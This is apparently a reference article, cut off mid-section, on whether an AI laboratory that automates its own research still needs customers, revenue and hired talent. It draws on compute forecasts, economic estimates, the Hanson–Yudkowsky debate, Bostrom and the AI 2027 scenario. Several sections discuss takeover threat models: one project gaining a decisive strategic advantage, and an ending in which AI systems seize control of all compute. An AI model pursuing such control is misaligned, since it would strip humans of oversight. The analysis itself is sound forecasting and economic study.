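# When AI does a laboratory's research: whether the leader still needs customers, revenue and hired talent

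## Why an AI leader needs customers, revenue and talent, and why it might stop

A frontier laboratory is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic are funded partly by investors and partly by selling the use of their models, through subscriptions or metered access for other companies' software. Google DeepMind belongs to a parent company with large businesses of its own. The usual explanation for how such a laboratory stays ahead is that its customers provide data and the money to buy chips, and that having many of them helps attract good researchers.

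The leading laboratories now delegate part of their research to AI systems and intend to delegate more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states the company's aim as safely building an automated AI researcher. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a leader may need its customers less but depend more on its chips, which often belong to someone else.

### What a laboratory does with its compute

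In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) divide AI research roughly into two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve resources. Research engineers write the code, monitor the runs, fix bugs, and build the datasets and simulated environments for training models. Together they train a model in stages, starting with a long run on a very large body of text and then training it further for particular kinds of work. The laboratory then runs the finished model for whoever wants to use it.

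Every stage uses compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, divides a laboratory's compute into six uses. The first is training runs, and the second is generating synthetic data, which is text and worked answers that an existing model produces for a new one to learn from. Research experiments are trial runs that test an idea before the laboratory uses it in a large run. Research automation means running AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, on the laboratory's own research. External deployment means running models for customers, and monitoring means using one model to check the output of others. For most purposes, two groups are enough. Research compute covers training, synthetic data, experiments and research agents, while serving compute handles customers' requests.

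Final training runs use a small part of research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final runs behind its released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other exploration. Research also competes for chips with serving models to users. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Revenue from customers therefore helps a laboratory pay for chips, but serving those customers uses chips that could otherwise be used for research.

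### The three flywheels

A commercial flywheel is a loop in which success with customers brings in data, money or staff that improve the model, and the better model wins more customers.

In the data flywheel, a laboratory trains its model on users' conversations, which show where the model does well and badly, and the improved model attracts more users. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts this among the network effects in the AI market, and an IMF article (2025) describes the result as a self-reinforcing concentration that shuts out competitors without enough data. OpenAI, the company with the most users, says in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that its more than one billion active users show it where its products help and where they get in the way, and that this feedback helps shape its research.

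This loop may never have been very strong. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic analysis of the market for AI models, accept that user data improves models but judge that it is not the main source of gains in quality. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans's result that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough. They add that synthetic data in effect lets a laboratory substitute compute for data. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) goes further and denies that access to data currently keeps anyone out of the market. To that extent, the loop was already weakening before AI systems did much research.

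The revenue flywheel is harder to dismiss. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes it in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Compute makes research possible, and research leads to stronger models and better products. More people then adopt the products, and the revenue buys more compute. Between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. These figures fit the loop, but they would look much the same if chips only limited how many customers OpenAI could serve, and Friar does say that more compute would have brought in customers faster.

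Revenue covers only part of a laboratory's costs. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, and sales at the late-2025 rate would have covered less than half of that. Investors and commercial partners make up the difference, mostly because they expect large sales later. The prospect of future customers therefore helps fund a laboratory's research before those customers pay.

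The talent flywheel depends on reputation and, again, on compute. Researchers want to work where they can run large experiments alongside other strong researchers. A successful laboratory can offer both, and the people it hires find better methods. Those methods lead to better models, whose success attracts more hires. Korinek and Vipra note that laboratories recruit by offering access to compute, and that a newcomer often has to pay a premium to hire people away from the leaders. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an early 2026 essay on automated AI research, cites pay packages in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars as proof that talent limits what the laboratories can do.

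### The decoupling argument

All three loops involve people outside the laboratory. Korinek and Vipra describe another loop that does not, which they call an intelligence feedback loop. A laboratory with better models for its own use makes faster progress on the next version. This loop depends on internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it.

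Internal deployment can give a company more than early access to a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a company may configure a model differently for internal use than for public release, give it privileged access, and use it for higher-stakes work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that the models the wider research community understands least are those used only internally. A forum post, *Model access for third parties*, says insiders may have better tools than the public because a laboratory may never release its best model, may release it late, or may restrict the public version in ways that don't apply to its own staff.

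Put together, these points give an argument for decoupling, meaning that a laboratory's progress stops turning on outside users, revenue or hiring:

1. AI systems can do most of the tasks that make up AI research.
2. The amount of AI labour, the research work that AI agents do, depends on compute and on model quality, that is, on how much useful research a laboratory's own model does per unit of compute.
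3. The better model is available first to the laboratory that built it.
4. So outside data, revenue and hiring lose weight, and compute and the laboratory's own models gain it.

The claim about research tasks has moved fastest. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, gives OpenAI's own figure that its agents produce more than three days of research output for each human day. But if agents do most tasks, including writing all the code, and people still have to choose the research programme, that choice limits how fast research can go. Toner and colleagues call this the Amdahl's law model, after the computer science rule that the parts of a process nobody has sped up come to limit the whole. They also describe an "expanding pie", in which each round of automation exposes new work that only people can do. Hyperdimensional places the remaining gap in generating interesting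 hypotheses and research agendas, and expects office politics to keep deciding how compute is divided among rival projects for as long as it is scarce.

A laboratory needs compute both to run its AI agents and to run the experiments they design. It could have a hundred thousand AI researchers and still lack the compute to test their ideas. For that reason, AI 2027 forecasts that experiments will take a growing share of a leading laboratory's compute as research labour becomes abundant. Judging how far clever agents can make up for missing experiments requires economic estimates.

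A better model reaches its maker first almost by definition, and Toner and colleagues confirm that researchers often use new models before the public can. A head start of a few weeks would give a laboratory little, but a year with agents doing most of the research might give it a great deal.

Even if all of this holds, the conclusion is not equally strong for the three flywheels. It follows most directly for hiring, since AI labour replaces the labour that the talent flywheel supplies. This may not happen at once. The forum post *The main impact from automated AI production* points out that automation can at first make each worker more productive, and so more worth hiring. The conclusion holds only partly for data, because a laboratory produces plenty of records of AI research in its daily work but has far fewer of nursing or tax law. The argument is weakest for revenue. Agents run on chips,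 which cost money, so a laboratory that replaces researchers with agents has moved its spending from salaries to compute without finding a new way to pay for it.

### Harder to catch, or dependent on the compute owner

If decoupling does happen, the leader may become entrenched, meaning that its lead persists or grows because being ahead makes it easier to stay ahead. Its better model does more research per chip, so the next model is better again, and rivals with weaker agents fall further behind. Korinek and Vipra add that this happens only if further progress does not become harder too quickly. If each improvement takes much more research than the one before, the leader slows down and its followers, still working on easier problems, narrow the gap.

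Leads have been short so far. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. Followers catch up by copying ideas, hiring people who know them, and training on the output of the leader's model. Epoch AI guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that training on a leader's output can make up for a good part of a tenfold disadvantage in compute, though probably not all of it. Automated research could stop some of this, because competitors can't train on the output of a model that its maker uses only internally, and AI agents don't take the leader's methods to a competitor as departing employees can.

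If the gap between the leader and its nearest rival widens as AI does more of the research, that would be evidence for entrenchment. Their relative compute would have to stay about the same, because a leader that bought more chips would pull away under any theory. A longer delay between a model's first internal use and its release would also be evidence for entrenchment, if the laboratory used the time for research. If rivals kept matching the leader within months while working with weaker models of their own, that would be evidence against it.

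The other conclusion is that power passes to the compute owners, the companies that own AI chips and data centres, whether they use them or rent them out. When people, data and ideas become cheap, whatever stays scarce becomes valuable, and its owner can ask for more. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The IMF article names Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as the companies that dominate AI computing capacity, and all four build their own AI models or have invested in a laboratory that does. Korinek and Vipra argued that Microsoft's position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider gave it enough leverage to "strangle" the laboratory. OpenAI has since spread its business across several providers, which Friar presents as a gain in resilience.

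Compute owners would be gaining power if they raised prices faster than their costs, took shares in laboratories in return for capacity, kept the best chips for their own researchers, or cut off a laboratory that rents from them. It would be evidence against this if laboratories could switch suppliers easily, or if a laboratory that rents stayed ahead of owners with more chips. High rents alone are weak evidence of the owners' power, because a laboratory will pay them as long as its research is worth more.

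Entrenchment and compute ownership can favour different companies. Suppose laboratory A's model does one and a half times as much useful research per chip as laboratory B's, but B has twice the chips. A's agents then do three quarters as much research as B's, so A is losing ground despite having the better model. A keeps its lead only if its advantage in quality grows faster than B's advantage in chips, or if somebody rents it more chips. Entrenchment and compute ownership would favour the same company if one laboratory had both the best model and its own chips.

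### A weak version and a strong one

Decoupling can mean two different things. In the weak version, an extra million users, an extra billion dollars of sales or another star researcher adds less to a laboratory's progress than it used to, though the laboratory would still want customers. A laboratory could show this by speeding up after it moves compute from serving customers to research, or by hiring fewer researchers without slowing down.

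The strong version is that a leader could do without customers altogether. Investors could fund it for as long as they stay patient, or a rich parent company could. The laboratory might also make money by using its model itself. *How the AI labs make profit (maybe, eventually)*, another forum post, gives the example of financial trading, where an advantage is worth less in total once a second firm has it, so a laboratory might earn more by keeping its model to itself than by selling access.

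*When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a July 2026 commentary in Big Technology, suggests that laboratories might stop selling access to their top models and instead sell products built with them. Such a laboratory would be replacing one kind of customer with another, so withholding the best model is not enough to establish the strong version. The commentary concedes that the change would probably demolish the laboratory's income from selling access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea that same week, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

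A laboratory without customers would also face what Toner and colleagues call the "last-mile" data problem. A model may need large amounts of real-world data about a task before it does that task well. A company could therefore automate AI research completely, without anyone's help, and still lack the data it needs to make its models useful in a hospital or a factory.

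## From the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate to the AI 2027 scenario

In late 2008, before any of today's leading AI laboratories existed, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a research project could sustain itself through its own improvements. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. "Foom" is their slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of both men's predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting "a fast, local increase in capability", where fast means weeks or hours. Much of the disagreement was about the word "local". Yudkowsky thought one project could improve that quickly while the rest of the world stood still by comparison, and Hanson did not.

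### A company that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It might sell a few minor patents, but it "will keep its main improvements to itself" and use them to make its own developers more productive. It continues until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. If the tools are AI models, UberTool is a decoupled laboratory that deploys its models internally and has almost no customers. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

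Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart knew what good computer tools would look like long before most people did, and his team used its own tools to build the next ones. The team still lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users.

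Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because he could improve too little of what he depended on. He borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new fissions each fission sets off. Progress sustains itself if each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement, and dies away if it leads to fewer. Someone writing better software still has to buy chips and electricity, and a company that keeps its trade secrets can't make its suppliers better. "Your cascades can only go through what you do locally," Yudkowsky wrote. By that standard, a laboratory that rents its chips is limited because its agents can improve its models but not the hardware they run on.

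He expected AI to get round this. An AI good enough to do AI research would be improving its own ability to do research, and it could also spread onto far more computers than it started with. He suggested, as one possibility, that it might find something to sell with practically unlimited demand, then rent a huge amount of computing power, "using only half of it to pay the bills". So even the best-known argument for a local takeoff includes a route that depends on customers. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2025, when, on Epoch AI's estimate, it divided its compute about evenly between research and customers.

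Yudkowsky said he would be "highly skeptical of an UberTool Corp that talked about discounted future cash flows", since people who believed in such a company wouldn't act that way. This seems too quick, because a laboratory that expects to dominate everything in five years still has to pay for its chips this year, and its funders will want to hear about cash flows.

### Hanson's case for sharing and trade

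In *Selections from my 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky"*, Hanson accused futurists of imagining that future groups will be far more self-sufficient than real ones ever are. He granted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but said that groups that trade were too, and that they remained well ahead. He also listed what must be true for a "local singularity", in which one small group suddenly outgrows the world. The first condition is very nearly a definition of decoupling: "Overall progress in that area must depend only on advances in this area". The group must also be able to keep producing those advances at will, and the advances must be enough to let it take over.

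Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay inside one project mainly because AI systems with different designs would in effect store what they had learned in different languages. An AI could therefore change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to another. Hanson thought this incompatibility was typical of young technologies, which come in many varieties before settling on standards. After that, he argued, "Loners who start all over from scratch rarely beat established groups".

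In his closing post, Hanson called locality "the real sticking point" and traced it to a distinction between architecture, a system's few basic design choices, and content, the many small useful things it contains. If AI improves mostly by accumulating content, and many developers with real customers share that content, the whole industry may grow very fast, but it is "pretty hard to imagine one AI project zooming vastly ahead of others". To do that, a project would need a series of powerful architectural insights that nobody else had. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times, but Hanson thought even this was "nowhere near enough" to take over the world.

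A research advantage helps a laboratory much less when most of its progress comes from outside. Suppose a laboratory finds a trick that makes its own research 50% faster. If nine tenths of the progress it benefits from happens elsewhere, the trick speeds it up by only 5% overall. If nine tenths happens inside, it gains 45%, and it can use that gain to find the next trick. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that a 50% advantage would not cascade much for a group that got most of its research from others, but he didn't expect AI projects to stay in that position.

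A laboratory can also take a middle course between isolation and trade. A reader of Hanson's essay pointed out that companies like Google use what outsiders produce while keeping some of their own tools private, and lose only the money they could have made by selling those tools. Yudkowsky similarly warned that a project could leave a sharing arrangement and "accumulate private advantages while monitoring open progress". Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of AI 2027, took up a related objection in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), that to take over, "one entity must have more innovation power than the rest of the world combined". A laboratory that reads everyone else's results and publishes none of its own can stay ahead with less than that, as long as it keeps adding something its rivals don't get.

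Hanson, who was thinking mainly of brain emulations, or software copies of human minds, also conceded an exception. One group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough when the computers to run emulations were already cheap. He listed conditions that stop a winner from getting too far ahead, including information leaks and dependence on suppliers. "When firms need inputs from each other, winner gains are also supplier gains," he wrote. In 2026 those suppliers are the compute owners. He also mentioned that competing developers could swap shares, so that nobody lost everything if another succeeded first.

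Hanson and Yudkowsky both made forecasts that now look wrong. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away. He also held that innovation is mostly "lots of little things", which could be true whether human-level AI takes a century or a decade to arrive.

### Bostrom's front-runner

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the dispute to a much larger audience and made it a question of how long a lead one project would need. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* credits the book with the term "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough for one project to dominate the world. According to a reader's 2020 summary of the relevant chapter, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought a project that reached strong superintelligence a few months before anyone else might have enough time to stop the others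 from following.

A lead of a few months is ordinary among AI laboratories, and so far it hasn't made any of them dominant. The advantage it gives depends on how much research the leader can do in that time. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2008 with emulated researchers who run ten thousand times faster than people. They would do almost a year of work in fifty minutes, so a state that got an improvement fifty minutes before its rivals could use it to find several more before they caught up.

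The argument therefore holds only if research is very fast and the front-runner keeps its results private while using them. When the book came out, Hanson complained that it hardly discussed the premise he had disputed in 2008, that one project could grow much faster than everything around it.

### What OpenBrain keeps and what it sells

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes a takeoff that happens mostly inside one fictional company, OpenBrain. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind in late 2025, and it "focuses on AIs that can speed up AI research". By mid-2027 it has automated most of its research and makes ten months' progress in one month.

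In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release its new model, Agent-2. It cites the model's dangers, but it also wants Agent-2 for its own research. In July it releases a small version of the next model, Agent-3, after rivals release systems nearly as good as Agent-2 was in January. So OpenBrain still responds to the market, holding a model back while it is well ahead and selling one when competitors are about to take its customers.

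The compute forecast that accompanies the scenario gives a similar explanation for 2027. Frontier releases slip because the models are so useful for the company's own research, and the share of compute that goes to customers falls. The forecast divides the leading company's compute as follows, in percent:

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
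| Synthetic data | 20 | 20 | 20 | 27 | 22 |
| Research experiments | 4 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 35 |
| Research agents | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Customers | 33 | 30 | 28 | 20 | 13 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

AI 2027 calls this split of compute "a best guess not an informed forecast". The research agents need surprisingly little. Their share stays at 6% because by then OpenBrain is short of experiments.

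The totals suggest something weaker than decoupling, even though customers' share of compute falls. The company's compute grows from 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 15 million in late 2027 (one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). Research compute, the first four rows of the table, grows about 4.4 times over that period. Nearly all of that growth comes from having more chips. Taking compute away from customers and monitoring adds less than a fifth. Even if the company stopped serving customers completely at the end of 2027, its research compute would rise by only about 16%.

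OpenBrain would also lose its income. In the forecast, annual revenue rises from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, when compute costs $100 billion. In absolute terms, the company gives its customers more than twenty times as much compute as in 2024. OpenBrain fits the weak version of decoupling, in which customers matter less to each step of research, but they still pay for the chips until the very end.

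Most of those chips belong to other companies. In the forecast, the leading company, OpenBrain, uses about 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027 but owns only 6%, and it needs about $90 billion to acquire even that much. Microsoft, Google and Amazon own 18% each. The forecast assumes that the owners keep building capacity and renting it to OpenBrain. But if OpenBrain really were about to outgrow the whole economy, the owners would have good reason to keep the capacity for themselves or demand a large part of the gains.

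The market does not decide who gets compute in either of the scenario's two endings. In one, the AI systems take control of everything, including compute. In the other, the US president uses emergency powers to shut down the rival American projects and has them sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises to about half. During the 2008 debate, the researcher Carl Shulman similarly doubted that any president who understood the situation would fail to nationalise such a firm. If he was right, a laboratory that no longer needs customers or new researchers might still depend on its government.

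### How the forecasts look in late 2026

The forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025 was close. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the number sold by then at roughly 20 million, with about 16 million of them running. For 2026, the forecast's tables give the leading company either $30 billion or $40 billion of compute spending. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI committed $50 billion, so if anything the scenario was too low on spending.

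The forecast was less accurate about how the compute would be used. It gave customers 33% of the leader's compute in 2024 and 30% in 2025. OpenAI seems to have moved in the opposite direction, from a larger share for research in 2024 to an even split between research and customers in 2025. The forecast's starting figures may also be wrong. It gave training runs ten times as much compute as experiments in 2024, but Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute that year went to research and experiments, not final training runs. Differing definitions could explain part of the gap, because a large trial run might count as either. Still, the rise in experiments' share of compute from 4% to 35% is the forecast's clearest sign of a laboratory shifting towards internal research, and some of that rise may come from too low a starting figure.

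The forecast was also wrong that Elon Musk's xAI would use all of its own compute. By 2026 SpaceX, whose AI division now competes with the other frontier laboratories, was renting capacity to two of them, Anthropic and Google. This is closer to Hanson's picture, in which competing firms still trade, than to a race in which each firm keeps what it has. It also makes the scenario more plausible in one respect, because OpenBrain needs compute owners who are willing to rent to a competitor.

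None of this tests the scenario's main claim. The delayed releases and the large shift of compute towards experiments belong to 2027.

### The case for broad automation

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute the starting point of this line of thought, arguing that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs. US labour productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. On their figures, research and development explains around 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth, while equipment and buildings explain about half. The economy spends roughly twenty times as much on all labour as on research labour, so an AI that can do both would create far more value through ordinary work.

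They also doubt that research will be automated first. They took fourteen tasks from an official description of a medical scientist's job and judged that only six could be done by abstract reasoning alone. Those six included only one of the five most important tasks. The rest called for things like laboratory work, coordination with other people or long projects. They conclude that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's job, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

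This would make customers more important to a laboratory over time. Erdil and Barnett expect progress to come mainly from building more computing infrastructure, and they advise laboratories to sell systems that do ordinary office work, because these will earn more than narrow research models. In their view, a laboratory that used its AI only for its own research would give up the largest market in history for work that cannot go very far without more chips.

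Some of the argument doesn't carry over to AI laboratories, though. Medical scientists handle toxic materials and tissue samples, whereas AI researchers do nearly all their work on a computer. Erdil and Barnett also expect little investment in research partly because most of its benefits go to other firms. That is true of research in general, but a laboratory that keeps a better model to itself captures much more of the benefit, and so might want to keep it.

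A deeper mismatch is that the article is about where economic value comes from, while a laboratory's lead depends on what makes its next model better. Both sides could be right, since ordinary work might produce nearly all the revenue while automated research decides which laboratory earns it. In the online discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of the authors agreed that AI will eventually match people at virtually everything, but denied that this undermines the thesis. That is correct, but it leaves open which company gets ahead before then.

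Daniel Paleka gives nearly the opposite account of what laboratories are doing. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), he writes that everyone serious about winning is trying to automate AI research, and that automating anything else has no point yet "except to raise capital (human or investment), or to earn money". That exception covers hiring, investors and sales, which are most of what the commercial flywheels provide. Paleka's laboratory has the opposite priorities to Erdil and Barnett's, but it still has to sell things. He is more persuasive on data, since a laboratory can train models on recordings of its own researchers at work.

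Erdil and Barnett think runaway software progress would be about as likely as not if AI research needed only researchers' effort. Because research also needs experiments, they call runaway progress "an unlikely outcome rather than a likely one". They point out that better programming tools have already automated a good deal of research work without any dramatic acceleration. They also admit that the evidence is poor and that they can't rule out AI research being an exception.

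### What each side has to assume

Yudkowsky's argument depends on improvements staying within the project that makes them. His technical reason for expecting this has not held up. Today's leading models have broadly similar designs, and followers have been quick to copy the leaders. Improvements now stay inside a laboratory mostly because of secrecy, which is a weaker barrier than the one he had in mind, but a laboratory can choose to strengthen it.

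Hanson's argument depends on each project getting most of its progress from outside. This was plainly true for most of the history of AI research. It could change without anyone refuting him, if laboratories stop publishing and a growing part of the useful work happens on their own servers. His point about suppliers is stronger, because keeping models secret does not give a laboratory its own chip factory.

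Bostrom's lead of months matters only if progress is fast when the leader gets there. If OpenBrain makes ten months of ordinary progress in one, a rival three months behind it in calendar time is two and a half years behind in capability, measured at the old pace. The gap can grow this large even if the rival follows the same path with a constant delay. Once progress slows, the same three months amount to a much smaller gap in capability, and the rival catches up unless the leader has used its lead to shut the rival out.

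Erdil and Barnett's argument depends on experiments being hard to replace with better thinking. If a million tireless AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking, the leader can pull away with the compute it has. But if they mostly wait for experimental results, the leader needs more compute and still depends on its customers, investors and landlords to get it. Erdil and Barnett said they knew of no good estimate of how strongly thinking and experiments depend on each other.

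## Estimates of how far AI labour can replace compute in research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they call a first empirical estimate of how well thinking can substitute for experiments. They started from a production function, an equation that relates a producer's inputs to its output. The inputs here are research compute and the research labour of people or AI agents. The output is better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips.

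The most important number in the equation is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a laboratory with plenty of labour can make up for a shortage of compute by planning experiments more carefully, dropping weak ideas early and learning what it can from small trial runs. If σ is below 1, extra labour helps less and less, because researchers eventually have to test their ideas on expensive hardware. At σ = 0, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without more compute achieves nothing. At σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, a 1% increase in labour always raises research output by a fixed percentage.

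### What a better model is worth in chips

The following example is this reference's own. Before automation, H human researchers with C units of compute produce R = H^a C^(1−a) units of research. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts relative to compute. With a = 0.55, doubling the researchers multiplies research by 1.46, and doubling the compute multiplies it by 1.37.

Now suppose AI agents replace all the researchers. The laboratory uses C₁ of its compute to run agents and C₂ to run experiments, with C₁ + C₂ = C. The agents supply qC₁ of labour, where q is model quality, so research is R = (qC₁)^a C₂^(1−a). Research is greatest when the agents get a fraction a of the compute, whatever the model quality. It is then proportional to q^a C.

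Doubling compute now doubles research, where before it added only 37%, because compute pays for the labour as well as the experiments. Doubling model quality multiplies research by 1.46, so a rival needs 1.46 times the compute to match a model twice as good as its own. The figure changes with the way the inputs combine:

| How labour and experiments combine | Compute needed to match a model of quality 2 with one of quality 1 | Compute needed to match quality 20 with quality 10 |
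|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 2.00 times | 2.00 times |
| Cobb-Douglas, a = 0.55 | 1.46 times | 1.46 times |
| Cobb-Douglas, a = 1/3 | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |
| Fixed proportions | 1.33 times | 1.05 times |

If the inputs are perfect substitutes, the laboratory can put all its compute into agents, and R = qC. If the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, it runs just enough agents to keep its experiments running, and R = Cq/(1+q). At q = 10, the agents use only an eleventh of its compute. A model twice as good frees about half of that eleventh for experiments, so R rises only slightly.

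Doubling compute doubles research in every row, so the dispute about σ is about how much a better model is worth. A compute owner does well under either view.

Laboratory A's model is again one and a half times as good as laboratory B's, but B has twice as many chips. If only the agents' labour counts, A does three quarters as much research as B. If experiments count too, with a = 0.55, A does about five eighths as much, and its model would have to be 3.5 times as good as B's for A to match B. With fixed proportions and a quality of 10 for B's model, A could never match B, because even a perfect model would do only 10% more research than B's with the same chips.

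The exponent of 0.55 is an assumption, though a thought experiment gives a similar value. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 forum post, compares companies that use the same total compute. The ordinary company has 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work, while the slow one has 800, none better than today's median, and a week. The post's guess is that the ordinary company would need at most a tenth of its year to achieve as much as the slow one. By symmetry, a company with 200,000 world-class researchers and fifty years of working time should be at least ten times faster than the ordinary one, and the post's best guess is twenty times.

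Large teams duplicate each other's work. Under one harsh adjustment for this, from the discussion below the post, fifty times as many workers are equivalent to only a fivefold gain in speed. The automated company would then have 250 times the effective labour, and a speed-up of ten to twenty times, which is itself a guess, implies an exponent between 0.42 and 0.54. Accounting for the researchers' higher quality would lower the exponent.

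Some readers didn't accept the symmetry between the slow and fast companies. The slow company would have 625,000 top-end chips for each researcher, and one commenter couldn't see how anyone would use them. Current ways of working are suited to the current mix of people and chips, so the slow company might fail for reasons that have little bearing on what a fast one would gain.

Laboratory spending suggests a lower exponent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the standard result that a firm that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If laboratories do minimise their costs, a is about a third, and a model twice as good is worth only 26% more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting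 AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that only experimental compute drives progress in algorithms, which would mean that better agents cannot replace any compute. They call this assumption plausible, but also say that it keeps the model simple.

How a laboratory divides its compute between research agents and experiments could help settle this. As the agents improve, their share should fall if σ is below 1, stay the same if σ is 1, and rise if σ is above 1. AI 2027's forecast for late 2027 has 6% of compute going to research agents and 35% to experiments, which looks like a σ below 1. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That is weak evidence for a high σ, because the agents' share started very small and they were taking over work that people used to do.

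### Two answers from the same 27 observations

Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A laboratory should have used much more compute per researcher if it could easily replace researchers with compute, and about the same amount if it couldn't. The strength of this response is called σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and compute per researcher rises by 2%, σ is 2.

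Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, at 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. If that is right, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a laboratory with millions of good agents could keep improving its algorithms for a while without more chips.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, which they calculated by dividing research compute by the compute used for training. Raw compute may be the wrong measure because the models that researchers want to improve keep getting bigger. A laboratory can have a hundred times its former compute and still be unable to run more experiments at close to full size. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable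 from zero, which would mean that research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions.

The two results differ because a unit of compute got cheaper, while the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. The laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. They were switching to the cheaper input if compute is counted in units, or paying more for something they couldn't do without if it is counted in frontier experiments.

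The data are not good enough to show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute in every laboratory and every year. The ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error by a constant factor would not matter, but a ratio that changed over time would distort both estimates. The distortion would be worst for the second, because the number of frontier experiments is that same ratio and so never changes in their data. They say this estimate "could be badly wrong". Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which is also hard to reconcile with a ratio of one to three, although the two sources may define training differently.

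The first estimate of σ fell from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but in their own theory compute becomes a bottleneck when σ is below 1. Using only the years from 2020 gave 1.49, with a wide margin of error. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

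### How large the experiments have to be

The second estimate makes sense only if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett (not Matthew Barnett, Erdil's co-author) tested this by listing 36 innovations used in the initial training of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and working out from the original papers how much compute the inventors had used.

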